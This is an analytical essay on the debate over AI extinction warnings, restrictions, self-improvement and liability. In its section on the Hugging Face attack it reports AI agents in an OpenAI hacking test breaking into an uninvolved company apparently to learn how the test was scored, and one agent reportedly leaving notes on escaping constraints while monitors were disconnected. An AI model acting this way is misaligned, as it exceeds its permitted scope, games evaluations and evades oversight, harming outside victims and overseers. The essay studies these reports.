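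Bender's version of the charge is more about shared beliefs than money. In their newsletter piece *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) quote a book in which Bender and Alex Hanna call AI's doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". They argue that both groups believe AI's development is inevitable, that AI will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will turn out well if people make the right choices.

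This describes Dario Amodei fairly well, since he thinks a pause is infeasible and that companies can build powerful AI safely. It doesn't describe Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a ban because they think development can be stopped and will end in extinction if it isn't. The guardian theory likewise fits a company that asks for a special role by saying it must stay ahead of less careful rivals, but not the Sanders-Casar bill, which would ban everyone, including Anthropic and OpenAI, from building superintelligence.

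Sara Hooker, an AI researcher and co-founder of the company Adaption, applies the complaint to the debate over the pace of AI development, where it fits better. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, she says a few large companies are arguing about who gets to set the pace and expect everyone else to accept the result. She heads a smaller company, so she has an interest in that argument too.

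Meredith Whittaker, a former Google manager, is president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app Signal. She said in futurezone's *Eine KI, die die Menschheit ausrottet* (2023) that warnings like Geoffrey Hinton's were implicit advertising because they made AI systems seem more powerful and important. She added that some of the people giving them might believe them. Her charge mostly concerns the warnings' effect, so it could be true even if nobody was using the danger as a pretext. She also said in Tages-Anzeiger's *Signal-Chefin über künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) that the hype was a good way to mislead or even sabotage efforts to regulate the industry.

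In an October 2026 BBC interview, Whittaker still said that fears of AI turning against humanity had no scientific basis and that careless use was the more immediate danger, according to El Mostrador's *Meredith Whittaker* (2026). She cited a CNN report that a chatbot used by American intelligence had invented information about a Chinese ship carrying nuclear material, and that the United States had prepared a military response. Correio Braziliense's *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (2026) reports her conclusion that nobody could call such a system superintelligent.

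If CNN's report is right, it is a strong argument for keeping unreliable software away from military decisions. It is a weaker argument against worrying about catastrophe, because a war between nuclear powers would itself be a catastrophe. We can also learn little from it about what a more capable system would do.

Writers on the American left split over the issue in September. Natasha Lennard's Intercept article *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) argues that presenting a choice between an AI apocalypse and AI redemption diverts attention from data centers and "AI war machines". Others thought the attack on Hugging Face had proved the alarm justified. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) argues against dismissing such alarm as "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates AI's power to the industry's benefit. Futrelle (2026), in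 *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, drew the lesson "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively". The attack makes present and future harms harder to separate, because agents that had escaped their developer's control harmed a real company, but it does not prove that superintelligence is near.

### What the warnings have done for the companies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) summarizes and rejects the theory that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI by suggesting that a system smart enough to kill all humans must be smart enough to do a customer's office work. Some history supports the theory. Hooker recalls that Sam Altman considered GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, and says the model now looks quaint. Such a false alarm is a reason to doubt the next warning, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to attract customers.

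In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. The warnings have not hurt business, according to the magazine. Anthropic was preparing a stock offering that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*.

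A high valuation could mean that the warnings work as advertising, that investors like the products and ignore the warnings, or that they dislike the warnings and invest anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing sales or investment before and after particular warnings, or comparing companies that warn with similar ones that do not.

Alexander's best evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Most were academics without a company affiliation, so they had little to sell. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. DAIR had already objected that academics enjoying an AI boom are largely "financially beholden to Silicon Valley". That is a reason to discount their judgment somewhat, but an individual's survey answer does not promote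 anything. The survey makes it unlikely that companies invented the fear, though they may still profit from it.

Evidence of a backlash is easier to find. On 3 September Sanders and Casar announced their ban, citing the companies' failures to control their own systems. A few days later the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and his warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030 drew more than 70 million views, according to The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. Coxon also wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, which is unlikely to be good publicity for either company. President Trump dismissed calls for guardrails and said that casting doubt on AI could benefit China. In November the four nonprofits that sued the leading companies used executives' warnings against them.

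Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* concludes that if the warnings are marketing, they are "a massive failure", because they could lead to pauses in data-center construction and spoil the companies' stock offerings. It also says that the whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with groups that oppose AI. Those rewards may explain why some employees speak out, but their employers don't receive them.

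AI companies have hardly won the public's trust. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) reported in June that only 16% of Americans in a Pew Research poll expected AI to be good for society, while 40% expected it to be bad. The rest expected equal amounts of good and harm or were unsure. The poll doesn't show how much of this pessimism came from talk of extinction, since people also worry about jobs, electricity bills and surveillance.

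A narrower version of the publicity theory could still be true. A warning might impress investors and frighten voters at the same time, and a company might accept the political trouble for the sake of the money, though nobody has shown that companies gained more from investors than they lost politically.

Critics have better evidence that warnings raise the standing of people inside the industry. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* describes a BBC interviewer who could answer Hinton's estimate of the risk only with a stunned "Wow". It also quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which journalists believe insiders and either ignore critics or treat them as token skeptics. Journalists do not ignore critics completely, since the BBC interviewed Whittaker. But engineers who can build a model have no special knowledge of how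 an economy or a government would respond to it.

Gebru thinks politicians make the same mistake. MDZ's *El discurso apocalíptico de la IA es una cortina de humo* reports that she said in September that they were acting on company press releases without asking mathematicians to assess the claims, and that the time between an announcement and a bill from Sanders was shrinking. She expected badly written laws. The Sanders-Casar proposal supports her on that point, because its first definition of superintelligence might have covered existing products.

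An episode in November also supports her. A mathematician at Anthropic said he believed that he and the company's Claude chatbot had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had verified the proof when Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was arriving, apparently in response. The same day, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause and a ban, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But the episode is poor evidence of a sales campaign, because Wang also urged the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable.

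### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

The claim that extinction warnings distract people from present harms is easier to test, at least among the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

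One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

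As expected, the headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than a catastrophe.

One result points the other way. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5% standard, three or four of that many tests would look significant by chance alone. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). In the third study the estimate was a rise of 0.11 points, with p = 0.45. Those two figures imply a standard error of about 0.15, so the 95% confidence interval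 is roughly

0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.2 to +0.4.

Any distraction effect consistent with the larger third study would therefore be very small. That study also used the better measurement, because its participants rated all the statements about each type of outcome, while those in the second study rated only one randomly chosen statement per type.

Some people have overstated what the experiments show. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites them as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

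Her caution is justified because participants did not have to choose between harms. They could give every harm a ten, but a committee that devotes its only hearing of the month to superintelligence cannot devote it to biased hiring software. The participants also read only a few headlines, once, in 2024, so the experiments cannot show what happens after months of alarming coverage or a real attack by AI agents.

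In news coverage, "distraction" could mean that present harms get a smaller share of articles about AI, or that they get fewer articles. Suppose a newspaper publishes 10 articles about AI a month, 6 of them on present harms. After a scare it publishes 30, with 9 on present harms. The share has fallen from 60% to 30%, but the number of articles on present harms has risen by half. Gebru could fairly complain about the share, and her opponents could fairly point to the number. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins for the point that alarmist coverage often uses themes of existential risk. That finding describes what some articles contain, but not which articles editors would have published otherwise.

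There is some evidence that fear of extinction took over parts of the official agenda. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how the public assesses risk, notes that the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances or loss of control, and the fourth dealt with AI's effects on society.

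Other officials also addressed present harms. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most powerful models. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. Sanders combined warnings of extinction with demands about jobs and electricity costs in his data-center bill, so in his case the fear of superintelligence seems to have helped those demands.

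Funding did not stop immediately either. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023, after a spring of warnings about extinction. That is an increase from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. One donor's grants are weak evidence, since foundations plan far ahead and might have given more if the warnings had not drawn their attention elsewhere.

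*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open whether talk of catastrophe affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented social and environmental harms less visible.

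Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that campaigns based on it have not mobilized people for long, and that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health raises concern more than hearing about extinction does. They wrote before Coxon's post reached its very large audience, but viewing a post takes much less commitment than joining a campaign.

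Gebru now makes a related complaint about national security. Around the beginning of December, she told CNN that treating AI mainly as a security issue does not help society, according to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. She worries that rivalry between countries, like talk of autonomous machines, can remove decisions about AI from public debate. This seems more plausible than a general distraction effect, because governments can classify security information and exclude the public from meetings about it.

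### The suspicion that safety talk excuses building

Some of the people who most fear superintelligence have the opposite complaint, that AI executives make the danger sound more manageable than it is so that building can continue. Albergotti reports that Liron Shapira calls this "tractability washing" and thinks Anthropic, which in his view makes building dangerous AI look acceptable, is perhaps the worst offender. Debating Shapira, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, said he thought Anthropic was well placed to work on the problem but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving toward superintelligence.

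Amodei's November essay revived the complaint. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that his plan for testing and pacing could become "safety-washing", in which companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible. This promise would be more reassuring if the company said in advance what findings would convince it and let an outsider judge whether it had made them.

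Whether an official approval does more harm than good depends on how well the tests work. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and evaluators catch 8 of them. Two dangerous models get through, so approval would make the public worse off only if it encouraged developers to release more than five times as many models. If evaluators catch only 1 of the 10, nine get through, and an increase of about 11% in the number of models would cancel the benefit. Westover and Sheffield think nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers. If they are right, the real situation is closer to the second case. But even a poor test can be useful if companies would have built just as many models without it.

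Evidence that companies understate the danger of their models is often evidence against the theory that they exaggerate it for publicity. If a company exaggerates what its models can do, outside testers should find them weaker than advertised. If it understates the danger, testers should find more problems than it admitted. A company could do both, by boasting to investors and reassuring regulators, but a critic would have to document each separately. Gebru's complaint and Westover and Sheffield's therefore can't simply be added together to make a stronger case that the companies are lying.

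The two complaints also lead to different laws. DAIR's disclosure and liability rules would let a company train a much larger model as long as it documented its data and paid for the harm it caused. A ban on superintelligence would prevent the larger model but leave a biased hiring program in use. Embedded evaluators might satisfy some people in both camps, but the camps would have to agree on what the evaluators should look for. Gebru would probably want them to check where the training data came from and how the company treated the workers who labeled it. Westover and Sheffield would worry that any evaluator who let the training continue had approved something that nobody understood.

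## The argument that restriction is unjustified even if its advocates are sincere

The proposals could be bad policy even if Amodei, Sanders, Yudkowsky and the others who want limits on AI are sincere. The singularity they fear may never happen, other countries may ignore the rules, or the delay may do more harm than it prevents.

### Whether self-improvement is running away

The best-known case against planning for runaway AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper groups AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming anything like a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it.

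Their prediction depends on how long people take to put an invention to use. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan separates inventing a method, such as the language model, from building products, such as a code editor, and from the slower process of adopting those products. The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes a 2025 example in which fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying users had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement, if it arrives, to follow the same pattern.

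In August 2026, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, estimated even longer periods in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He wrote that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of use at scale. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car in 1987, and the night before he wrote the essay, a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco failed to drop him off at his house. When a reader suggested that these periods were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology he had mentioned.

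Brooks also publishes predictions with dates attached and grades them each January. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), he still expects no robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and thinks he has been slightly too optimistic overall.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden mass unemployment. It is a weaker reply to Good's argument, because an intelligence explosion would take place inside a few companies that write the software, own the computers and use their own models first. A dangerous system can also do harm without being adopted by its victims. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns readers not to change their view of AI's future because one model disappoints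 them, as GPT-5 did many. That is sensible, but the same caution applies to impressive models, and the warning leaves open what evidence would count against the thesis.

Yann LeCun, who left Meta and now heads the start-up AMI Labs, argues that a superhuman system cannot appear overnight and rule humanity, because AI evolves gradually in many fields. According to the South Korean outlet iNews24, he said this in Seoul on 12 October and added that current models mostly reproduce knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. That exception is awkward for his argument, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software development.

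Other skeptics say the real obstacle is missing ideas. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He calls recursive self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets companies skip the technical questions. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told the French newspaper Libération that superintelligence is a science-fiction term, and that talking about it does harm once it dominates public debate (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*). They are right that no one has a design. But the companies claim that AI will help find one, and researchers can at least measure how much it helps now.

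*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from the economics of innovation. It distinguishes AI that could do all AI research from self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no more people or chips. I. J. Good assumed that the first would lead to the second, but it might not, because ideas could get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In most industries that economists have studied, ideas do get harder to find, and steady progress takes more and more researchers.

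Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from more capable AI) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

For the first quantity, they note that the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. Models have gained about 6.5 points on it whenever computing power grew by a factor of about 2.7, and a better algorithm should have the same effect as more computing power, so the last quantity is 6.5. The loop sustains itself if each additional point raises research productivity by at least

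1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15,

or 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become roughly ten times as productive. The loop therefore seems to be real but not yet self-sustaining.

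The estimate is very rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say. The 9% is an average, and they believe the effect is growing. If it started near zero and rose steadily, the effect of the latest point would be about twice the average, or 17%, which is above the threshold. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the effect of the latest point would be about 9%, well below the threshold. Whether the threshold has been passed therefore depends on whether engineers can judge their own productivity, and there is reason to doubt that they can. In a METR experiment with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

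The threshold may also be wrong. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research resources as a whole were growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, but algorithms were still improving at the same pace, the first quantity would fall to about 0.68 and the threshold would rise to 23%.

Most of the recent evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, warned that full recursive self-improvement might make it harder for humans to keep control. It also compared the company's models with human researchers at choosing a project's next step. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April, compared with 50% for 2025 models. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research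 and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is better evidence because it comes from outsiders, although they relied on Anthropic's data. It still does not show that the process has become self-sustaining. Anthropic was buying more computing power during the same period, and the pace might level off if it stopped adding more.

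One reason it might level off is that experiments take time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that each leading laboratory's effective workforce would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, most of them AI. But suppose that half the time in a research project goes into thinking and coding, and half into waiting for experiments to run. AI that does the first half ten times as fast shortens the project to

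0.5 / 10 + 0.5 = 0.55

of its former length, so the work goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking and coding would only double the speed. The laboratory would need more chips, or ways to learn as much from smaller experiments, to go faster than that.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the problem similarly but adds the delay before an improvement makes the next round of research more productive. A waiting period like Amodei's would lengthen that delay, so it would be most useful if the loop is strong and would achieve little if the loop is going to die out anyway.

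Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the typical expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple in speed by 2029. The typical skilled forecaster gave an 8% chance. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. More than 20 researchers wrote in September that some tentative extrapolations point to AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*.

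The critics are right that nobody has demonstrated runaway AI progress. How much this matters depends on the proposal. A law that requires companies to measure and report how much AI speeds up their research is easy to justify now, because Cunningham and colleagues lacked the data they needed for their most important number. A worldwide halt to large training runs would cause large losses immediately, and its advocates have to persuade people that waiting for better evidence is too dangerous. They can fairly say that once the evidence is conclusive, there may be little time left to act.

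### What the attack on Hugging Face shows

In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun thinks incidents like the July attack, which settled the question of danger for some people, are entirely preventable. He told her that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but that OpenAI had put them in a badly designed test environment that leaked. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that OpenAI's management was responsible.

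Some security specialists agree. Bitdefender says that news reports about an AI "going rogue" miss the point, which is that OpenAI failed to isolate its testing system properly. The title of Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* gives the same diagnosis. Both companies sell protection against intruders, so they may be inclined to see a security problem, but they also know what adequate isolation looks like.

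Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* presents the attack as further evidence that OpenAI's models are misaligned. It cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that one agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems, apparently for future versions of itself, explaining how to escape the company's internal constraints. One source said that in earlier tests, monitoring systems had stopped working because something had disconnected them. Reuters could not establish whether these events were connected to the attack.

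LeCun's "exactly" is too strong. OpenAI had asked its agents to demonstrate their hacking skills in a test, and they attacked a company that had no part in it. METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that an agent can follow an instruction and still do something its operator never wanted. He said an agent told to test security may do so by breaking in, because it lacks a person's common sense about where to stop.

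Researchers roughly define a misaligned agent as one that pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, even if it has no grudge or desire for freedom. An agent that training has rewarded for high scores may pursue the score. The agents could therefore have been misaligned while doing what training taught them, and OpenAI could also have been negligent in how it contained them.

The disagreement is about whether better containment will be enough. If it will, governments should require secure test environments and punish companies that neglect them, but they need not limit how capable the models become. If it won't, each new generation of models will be better at finding gaps, and engineers will have to close all of them every time. To help decide between these views, researchers could put agents in a well-sealed copy of the internet, tell them clearly which systems are off limits, and count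 how often they attack those systems anyway. A falling rate in more capable models would support LeCun, and a rising one would suggest that containment will have to keep improving.

The defense worked better than the containment. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company's AI agents then reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told CBS News that the internet's variety also protects it, since an attacker would face millions of routers made by different manufacturers and running different software. Vardi replied, in effect, that an attack could be a disaster without reaching the whole internet, and he is more worried about an industrial accident.

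Geoffrey Hinton compares the summer's incidents to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026). He thinks AI's equivalent of Chernobyl could come this year or next, perhaps as a worldwide power failure or a hack that stops global payments for a week. The comparison does not depend on agents having wills of their own, because the presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island blamed people more than equipment, including poorly trained operators and complacent regulators. The government then tightened its rules. If OpenAI was simply careless, that is an argument against banning superintelligence but a fairly strong argument for inspections.

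### Rivals, evasion and China

In May 2023, Thomas Knapp, who directs a libertarian advocacy group, argued in The Garrison Center's *Regulatory Capture Won't Stop the Singularity* that if machines are going to surpass people, they will do so whatever governments decide. He said some regimes would openly ignore a global framework and others would secretly evade it, and those that did so most successfully would get the benefits of AI first. He traces the process back at least 3.3 million years, to the first toolmakers.

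These claims are not fully consistent. If the countries that evade the rules get ahead, the rules must be slowing the countries that obey them, so a law can affect when the singularity arrives and who builds it. The history of tools shows that people keep inventing things, but it is little evidence of how quickly a particular invention has to follow. A ten-year delay would matter a great deal to someone who thinks alignment can be solved in that time.

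Evasion also costs time. If the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a secret project that has only one kth of the computing power a model takes today would have to wait about

ln k / ln 3

years before it could train an equally capable one. A project with a tenth of the computing power would be about two years behind, and one with a hundredth would be about four years behind. The delay would be longer if the ban also slowed the research that makes training cheaper. An agreement that some countries violate can therefore still buy time, though it cannot hold indefinitely.

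Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, accepts part of Knapp's objection. In ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an Estonian interview, he says nobody can prevent software from spreading, and concludes that manufacturers must build a safety lock into chips. Few companies can make advanced chips, so this is more realistic than trying to stop files from spreading online. But the lock would not affect chips people already own, and China is trying to make more of its own.

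Whether China would join an agreement depends partly on what its leaders believe. Knapp assumes that the first country to build a superintelligence wins a prize. Suppose that a government values this prize at V, would lose L if the system escaped control, and puts the chance of that at p. Building it is worthwhile compared with a world in which nobody does if

(1 − p) × V > p × L.

If the loss would be nine times as large as the prize, a government should build the AI only if p, the risk of that loss, is below 10%. A government that puts the risk higher would prefer that nobody build one. But if it expects a rival to build one regardless, holding back would not protect it from the loss, so it may decide to compete. An agreement therefore requires that both governments take the danger seriously and can check on each other. The China objection is strongest if the critics are also right that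 the danger is small.

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its own statement, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. The talks contradict the claim that China refuses to discuss the subject, but neither government has agreed to limit anything. An incident channel would be useful even to two countries racing each other, just as the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was useful during the nuclear arms race.

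The American lead is modest and hard to measure. In late September, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 58 points. The Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest-scoring open-weight model. By November, Moonshot AI had almost caught up with GPT-6 Astra on a different index. Amodei's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lead falls between what these two comparisons suggest. Models can also do better on tests than in real work, particularly if companies train them for the tests.

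A small lead makes it riskier for the United States to stop alone, and the Sanders-Casar pause would start without waiting for China. The objection is much weaker against rules that cause little delay. Reporting incidents and securing test environments would not give Chinese companies several months to gain ground, and better security would make it harder for them to steal American models. The small lead is also a reason for American officials to negotiate, since they cannot count on having one in a few years.

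### The cost of delay

*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that superintelligence is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. The article replies to Andrea Miotti's call in the same magazine for a treaty banning the technology. AI might design a universal vaccine, or help people deal with climate change, famine or an approaching asteroid. Blocking it out of fear may mean giving up the best protection against these other threats.

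The argument is stronger for some threats than for others. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that an asteroid or comet has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. Ten years without better asteroid defenses would add a risk of about one in ten million, far too little to outweigh even a small risk from AI. Pandemics are a much stronger example, since they kill people regularly and someone could use AI to cause one. But most of the proposed bans would leave existing models available, along with specialized vaccine-design programs that stay below the limits on computing power.

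The greatest harm from delaying AI may be the ordinary deaths that continue in the meantime. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, noted in an April 2024 discussion below Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) that about 0.7% of people die each year. That is 56 million people in a population of eight billion. If advanced AI would prevent those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than would die because of it.

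Barnett's figure assumes that AI would end death as soon as it arrived. It is easy to relax this. If AI would prevent a fraction f of deaths, a delay of T years has to lower the risk by about

0.7 × f × T percentage points.

| Length of delay | AI would prevent all deaths | AI would prevent 10% | AI would prevent 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.7 points | 0.07 points | 0.007 points |
| 5 years | 3.5 points | 0.35 points | 0.035 points |
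| 10 years | 7 points | 0.7 points | 0.07 points |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, accepted 0.7 points as the threshold for people who care mostly about the present population. He thought a one-year pause at the right moment, around the time AI matched people at nearly everything, would improve the odds by at least ten points. He also guessed that it would provide about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett thought the total risk was not much above 10%, so he doubted that any single measure could improve the odds that much.

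If they are both roughly right, a short, well-timed pause is much better than a long one. Suppose the risk is 10% and a ban would remove it entirely. On Barnett's most optimistic view of AI, a ban lasting more than about 14 years would cause more deaths among people now alive than it prevented. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the ban could last well over a century before it did more harm than good to them. People who also count future generations would accept far longer delays, since extinction would prevent all of them from living.

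Any risks a rule creates have to be subtracted from its benefits. Richard Ngo, another participant in the discussion, thought that regulation strong enough to satisfy the most worried people had a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism, or of leaving alignment to governments that would handle it worse than companies. If a ten-year ban lowered the risk from AI by five points but added two points of risk from tyranny, the net reduction of three points would have to outweigh the ban's other drawbacks. Wei Dai, whose parents had lived under a totalitarian government, supported a pause partly because he expected advanced AI to make totalitarianism more likely.

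These numbers are not measurements, but they do show that anyone who rejects every delay has to believe either that AI will save lives very quickly or that delay will barely reduce the risk. Some delay is also happening without any law against superintelligence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-center projects in the first three months of 2026.

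### Liability and market discipline

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposes a slowdown and says market incentives and legal liability are the best safeguards, according to NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*. David Sacks relied on the same two forces when he told Anthropic and OpenAI that slowing down would be in their own interest. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put more emphasis on openness, saying at a conference in Paris in June 2025 that companies that want AI to be safe should develop it in the open and not ask people to trust work done out of sight.

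Liability has advantages over licensing. Officials do not have to predict which model is dangerous, since a company pays only if it causes harm. The company also knows more about its models than any regulator and can choose the cheapest precaution. Liability suits the attack on Hugging Face well, because the victim knows who attacked it and can calculate its losses. If OpenAI was as careless as LeCun believes, other companies would learn from a large judgment against it to seal their test environments.

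In a December 2017 post, Rodney Brooks favored punishing harmful conduct. He argued that anyone who dislikes swarms of killer drones should try to ban what the drones do, since engineers could build them without AI. He also asked supporters of regulation to name one person who would have to behave differently under their rules, and to explain how that change would make the world safer. Nobody had given him an explicit proposal at the time. Today's bills do name the people and what they must do. It is harder to explain how the rules would make the world safer, particularly for a limit on computing power that would stop dangerous and harmless models alike.

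Customers can discipline a company only for harms they notice and care about. A bank will stop using an AI model that loses the bank money, but it may keep using one that does its banking work well even if that model has attacked someone else. Liability is supposed to address this by making the company pay outsiders for their losses.

It cannot do so when the loss is larger than the company. If p is the chance of a disaster, H the damage and W everything the company owns, then the company's expected payment is at most

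p × (the smaller of H and W).

Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion a year and lowers the annual chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 1,000. It saves the public an average of $10 billion a year, so it is clearly worth buying. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than $1 trillion, so the precaution saves it only $1 billion a year in expected payments. Lawyers call a defendant that can't pay the full damages judgment-proof. If the company cares only about money, it will not spend the $2 billion, and the danger will remain too high even if the company is rational and the courts are efficient.

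Maxwell Tabarrok argues that companies take better account of the distant future than politicians do. A farmer who is about to retire still has a reason to look after the soil, because ruined land would sell for less, while a politician about to leave office has no such reason. This argument holds for many risks, but the price of a farm or a share can't fall below zero. Once it reaches zero, the owner is no worse off if the disaster is a hundred times larger. After human extinction, there would be no courts and no one left to sue.

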